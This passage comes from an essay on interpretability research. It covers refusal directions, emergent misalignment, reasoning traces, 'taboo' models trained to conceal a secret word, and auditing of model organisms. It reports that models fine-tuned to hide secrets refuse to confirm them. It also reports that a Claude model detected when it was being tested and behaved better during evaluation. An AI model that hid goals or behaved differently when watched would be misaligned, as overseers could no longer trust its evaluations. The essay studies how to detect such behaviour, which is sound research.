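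Arditi and colleagues described the result as an existence proof and acknowledged that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The single direction is therefore more useful for controlling refusal than for describing what the model represents.

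### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied it in a Qwen 2.5 chat model with 14 billion parameters, about 113 times as many as GPT-2 small. Soligo and Turner were both MATS fellows, which suggests they were new to AI safety but not necessarily to research.

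To keep the change small enough to inspect, they trained only nine rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible form of LoRA. For an input $x$, each adapter adds

$$b\,(a \cdot x)$$

to the output of one part of the model, where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. The adapter reads a single number from the input and writes it along a fixed direction. All the misalignment in this model therefore came from nine numbers per token. Soligo and colleagues found that differently trained misaligned models ended up with similar internal representations of misalignment, from which they extracted a shared direction.

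They then asked why a model trained on one kind of bad advice learns to be bad in general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to give only that kind of bad advice, but they had to add a penalty during training. The general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, so Casper's complaint about IOI, that a person could guess the solution in advance, doesn't apply here.

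Misaligned models of this sort may themselves be turning into a shared test case. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compared three of them, trained on medical, finance and sports data. On prompts outside their training subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The question in the paper's title is the same one that earlier researchers asked about IOI.

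### Steps in written reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences in the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, which may run to thousands of words. They cite the IOI, greater-than and docstring papers as examples of research on how a model produces one token, an approach they consider too fine-grained for a model that keeps reading its own output.

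They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They gave it 1,000 maths problems, picked 10 that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

To measure how much a sentence matters, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they discarded the runs in which the model wrote a similar sentence anyway. They then compared the final answers using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

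$$\text{importance} = \sum_{a} p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once,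 misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's internals. They looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and they blocked all attention to a sentence to see which later sentences changed. Both measures agreed only loosely with the resampling results, with average rank correlations of about 0.2. Attention also depends partly on where a sentence comes in the solution, and blocking it puts the model in an unusual state, much as setting heads to zero does. The researchers called the work preliminary.

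This project is the furthest of the four from the tutorials. Its main method doesn't use activations, so by itself that method isn't mechanistic interpretability. Bogdan was a MATS participant working with Nanda in the summer of 2025, but we can't tell from that which tutorials, if any, Bogdan did beforehand.

### Secret words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced the "taboo" models in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They fine-tuned 20 copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. Each model also learned never to confirm a correct guess.

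They then tried to recover the words. Some methods used only the model's answers, while two used its activations at layer 32, one with the logit lens and the other with a ready-made SAE from Gemma Scope. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | One guess per attempt | Five guesses per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | not tested |
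| Prompts written to trick the model | 17.5% | not tested |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after some play | 70% | not tested |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% | not tested |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE | 35% | 55% |

Another model that just read the hints did best, with only one guess per attempt. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model that was really hiding a goal wouldn't give clues about it. This is a fair point about future uses, but these models do give clues, so they can't show that looking inside is worth the effort. The researchers also helped the two internal methods by choosing layer 32 because the secret words often showed up there, which they could check only because they knew the words.

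Cywiński is the weakest example of a newcomer. Cywiński had been researching the interpretability of vision models as a doctoral student since October 2024, and had released work using SAEs on image generators before the taboo paper. Cywiński was at most new to language models, and had learned the method on models other than GPT-2 small.

### What these projects can't show

The table compares the four projects with the tutorials' defaults.

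| Project | Model size compared with GPT-2 small | Close to what tutorials taught | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 15 to 580 times | Crediting individual heads for an output | Comparing chat models' responses to whole requests |
| Emergent misalignment | 113 times | Finding and using directions in activations | Training the model to misbehave |
| Written reasoning | 113 times | Attention patterns, switching off heads | Resampling whole solutions |
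| Secret words | 73 times | Logit lens, ready-made SAEs | Training models with a secret, guessing from hints |

The projects refute the strongest version of the charge, that the tutorials' defaults kept newcomers from studying anything else, but they are poor evidence about what most newcomers did. All four papers came at least partly out of MATS, and Nanda co-authored each one. Nanda also chose them for the 2025 guide, presumably because they had gone well. According to the MATS profile page *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has worked with about 60 participants. The four papers have only eight lead authors, so most of those participants are not among them. The papers also leave out anyone who worked through the notebooks alone and stayed with IOI, or who tried a large model and got nothing worth publishing.

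These examples also fit the idea that what newcomers study depends more on their mentors than on tutorials. Nanda had written tutorials that used GPT-2 small, but people Nanda supervised worked on chat and reasoning models.

### What made moving cheaper

The 14-billion-parameter models in two of these projects are normally too big to run on a free Colab account. By 2025 a newcomer could rent a suitable GPU or use nnsight's hosted models instead.

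TransformerLens was slower to support larger models. In September 2025 Nanda still recommended it mainly for models of up to 9 billion parameters, although version 3, then in early testing, worked well with larger ones. Version 3 came too late to explain the four projects, because the guide that mentions it already lists them as work to build on.

Language models helped most with setting up new tasks. Cywiński and colleagues used one to write the training conversations for all 20 taboo models, and Bogdan and colleagues used another to label the function of every sentence. Earlier researchers would have had to do this work by hand or write fixed templates, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Cywiński and colleagues also put their trained models online, so others could skip the training.

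AI help with code is harder to measure. In 2025 Nanda thought that MATS participants had improved strikingly within about six months, and attributed much of this to better language models. That is only an impression, and the programme may also have been attracting stronger applicants. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that they used language models to write code, generate datasets and implement standard methods. They trained 157 models for the study, which would have been a lot for a small team to set up without help.

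### The pragmatic turn and its critics

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet. The team changed direction mainly because newer models behave in ways worth investigating and because ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress.

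The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated methods only when these fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at detecting that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that vector during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk given at the same time, Nanda pointed out that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

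It is a good example of a simple method solving a practical problem where SAEs did no better, but it is only one example. The 8% figure also calls for caution, because subtracting a vector can damage a model in other ways, and that damage might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team acknowledges that this is hard to rule out.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who is on OpenAI's interpretability team but writes in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of full understanding. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. Gao argues that researchers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

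Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can measure a circuit's faithfulness, or replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

As evidence of progress, Gao offers a comparison with the IOI circuit, whose attention heads have 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 in all. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao partly concedes, because the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an existing model, without changing it.

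One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that self-repair and negative heads make even partial answers unreliable. Wang and colleagues had found both in the IOI circuit. A second commenter welcomed the disagreement because the field would learn more if OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried different approaches than if everyone followed one. A third wanted to return to one-layer models and understand them completely before trying anything larger.

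In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger called yogesh raises a different objection. Research can be judged by whether it helps people understand a model or by whether it improves some measure of the model's behaviour. Pragmatic researchers, yogesh argues, put effort into working with internals but then have to beat methods that skip that work. Their projects continue if they do, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works.

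The taboo models illustrate the problem. The model that read the hints won easily on the second scoreboard. On the first, the logit lens had shown that the secret word is most visible in the middle-to-late layers, which the hints couldn't reveal. But yogesh offers only one worked example, a method from Anthropic in which one language model describes another's activations in words and may describe things that aren't there. This example shows that a method can do poorly on both scoreboards, but not that research aimed at understanding has stopped. Gao's group is evidence that such research continues.

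### Model organisms as a new default

Recent advice has changed the default methods and tasks as well as the default models. A newcomer who follows it will start with a prompt or a steering vector, often to find out what a model organism was trained to do. Nobody has counted how many newcomers follow this advice, so it is unknown whether their work is as concentrated as before.

The new default is to compare several methods, including some that don't use a model's internals, which makes it less risky in one respect. But steering vectors, probes and SAEs all assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Where that assumption is wrong or too simple, all three can mislead in the same way, and only prompting offers an independent check.

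In July 2026 Szablewski and colleagues examined a possible flaw in the new tasks. Most of them worked at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme. Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished chat model on data about a single behaviour. The team suspected that this leaves unnaturally obvious traces, so that methods look better on model organisms than they would on a model that had picked up the behaviour by itself.

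They gave small models three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and seven training methods. Six methods added the quirk after the model's normal training, using conversations that show it, documents that describe it, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added it to the preference data from OLMo's original training. Including some repeats, they made 61 model organisms.

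A stronger quirk is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four techniques: steering, the logit lens, a variant called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They left SAEs out of the main results because SAEs gave so little usable signal.

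They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model with a different base. The table shows how often activation oracles led to the right quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven kinds of training, on average | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original training data | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
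| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The same technique could therefore look fairly good or nearly useless depending on who built the test. No simple rule predicted which training methods would make a quirk hard to find. Earlier research had found that mixing in unrelated text hides a quirk, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles here, doing so lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and sometimes with the base model.

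Students may be harder to interpret because they are trained on another model's ordinary answers and not on the odd training data. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every technique on organisms made in several ways, including students, and reporting how strongly each organism shows its behaviour. They also found that techniques worked best when the researcher could compare the organism with the model it came from, which an auditor of a real system often can't do.

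Their models were very small and their quirks harmless, so the percentages may not carry over to a large model that hides something serious. Still, the kind of flaw the study found could make many results too optimistic, because existing collections of model organisms tend to cover several behaviours but only a few ways of building them. The organisms that Szablewski and colleagues cite include the taboo models, which other researchers have since used to demonstrate activation oracles.

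### New methods on GPT-2 small

One advantage of GPT-2 small over a model organism is that nobody planted the behaviour. Researchers also still try new methods on it. Goodfire, for example, used the greater-than task to test cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had developed for its own models. These transcoders take the input to one layer's MLP and use a large set of features to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire trained 589,824 features. The greater-than task suited the method because earlier researchers had traced much of its computation to MLP neurons.

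For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the transcoders revealed features that favour later years and some that nobody had reported, including one that favours even numbers after an odd year. But the match with the earlier account was imperfect. In that account, neurons raise the score of any year after the one in the prompt. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mostly favoured years above 60 regardless of the prompt, so it could support 62 even when the war had started in 90.

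The cause of this discrepancy is uncertain. The feature may behave differently in combination with others, or the scoring method, designed for ordinary neurons, may not suit transcoders. Goodfire also chose all the features using that one prompt, whereas the earlier study averaged over many, so repeating the selection with more years would be a sensible next step.
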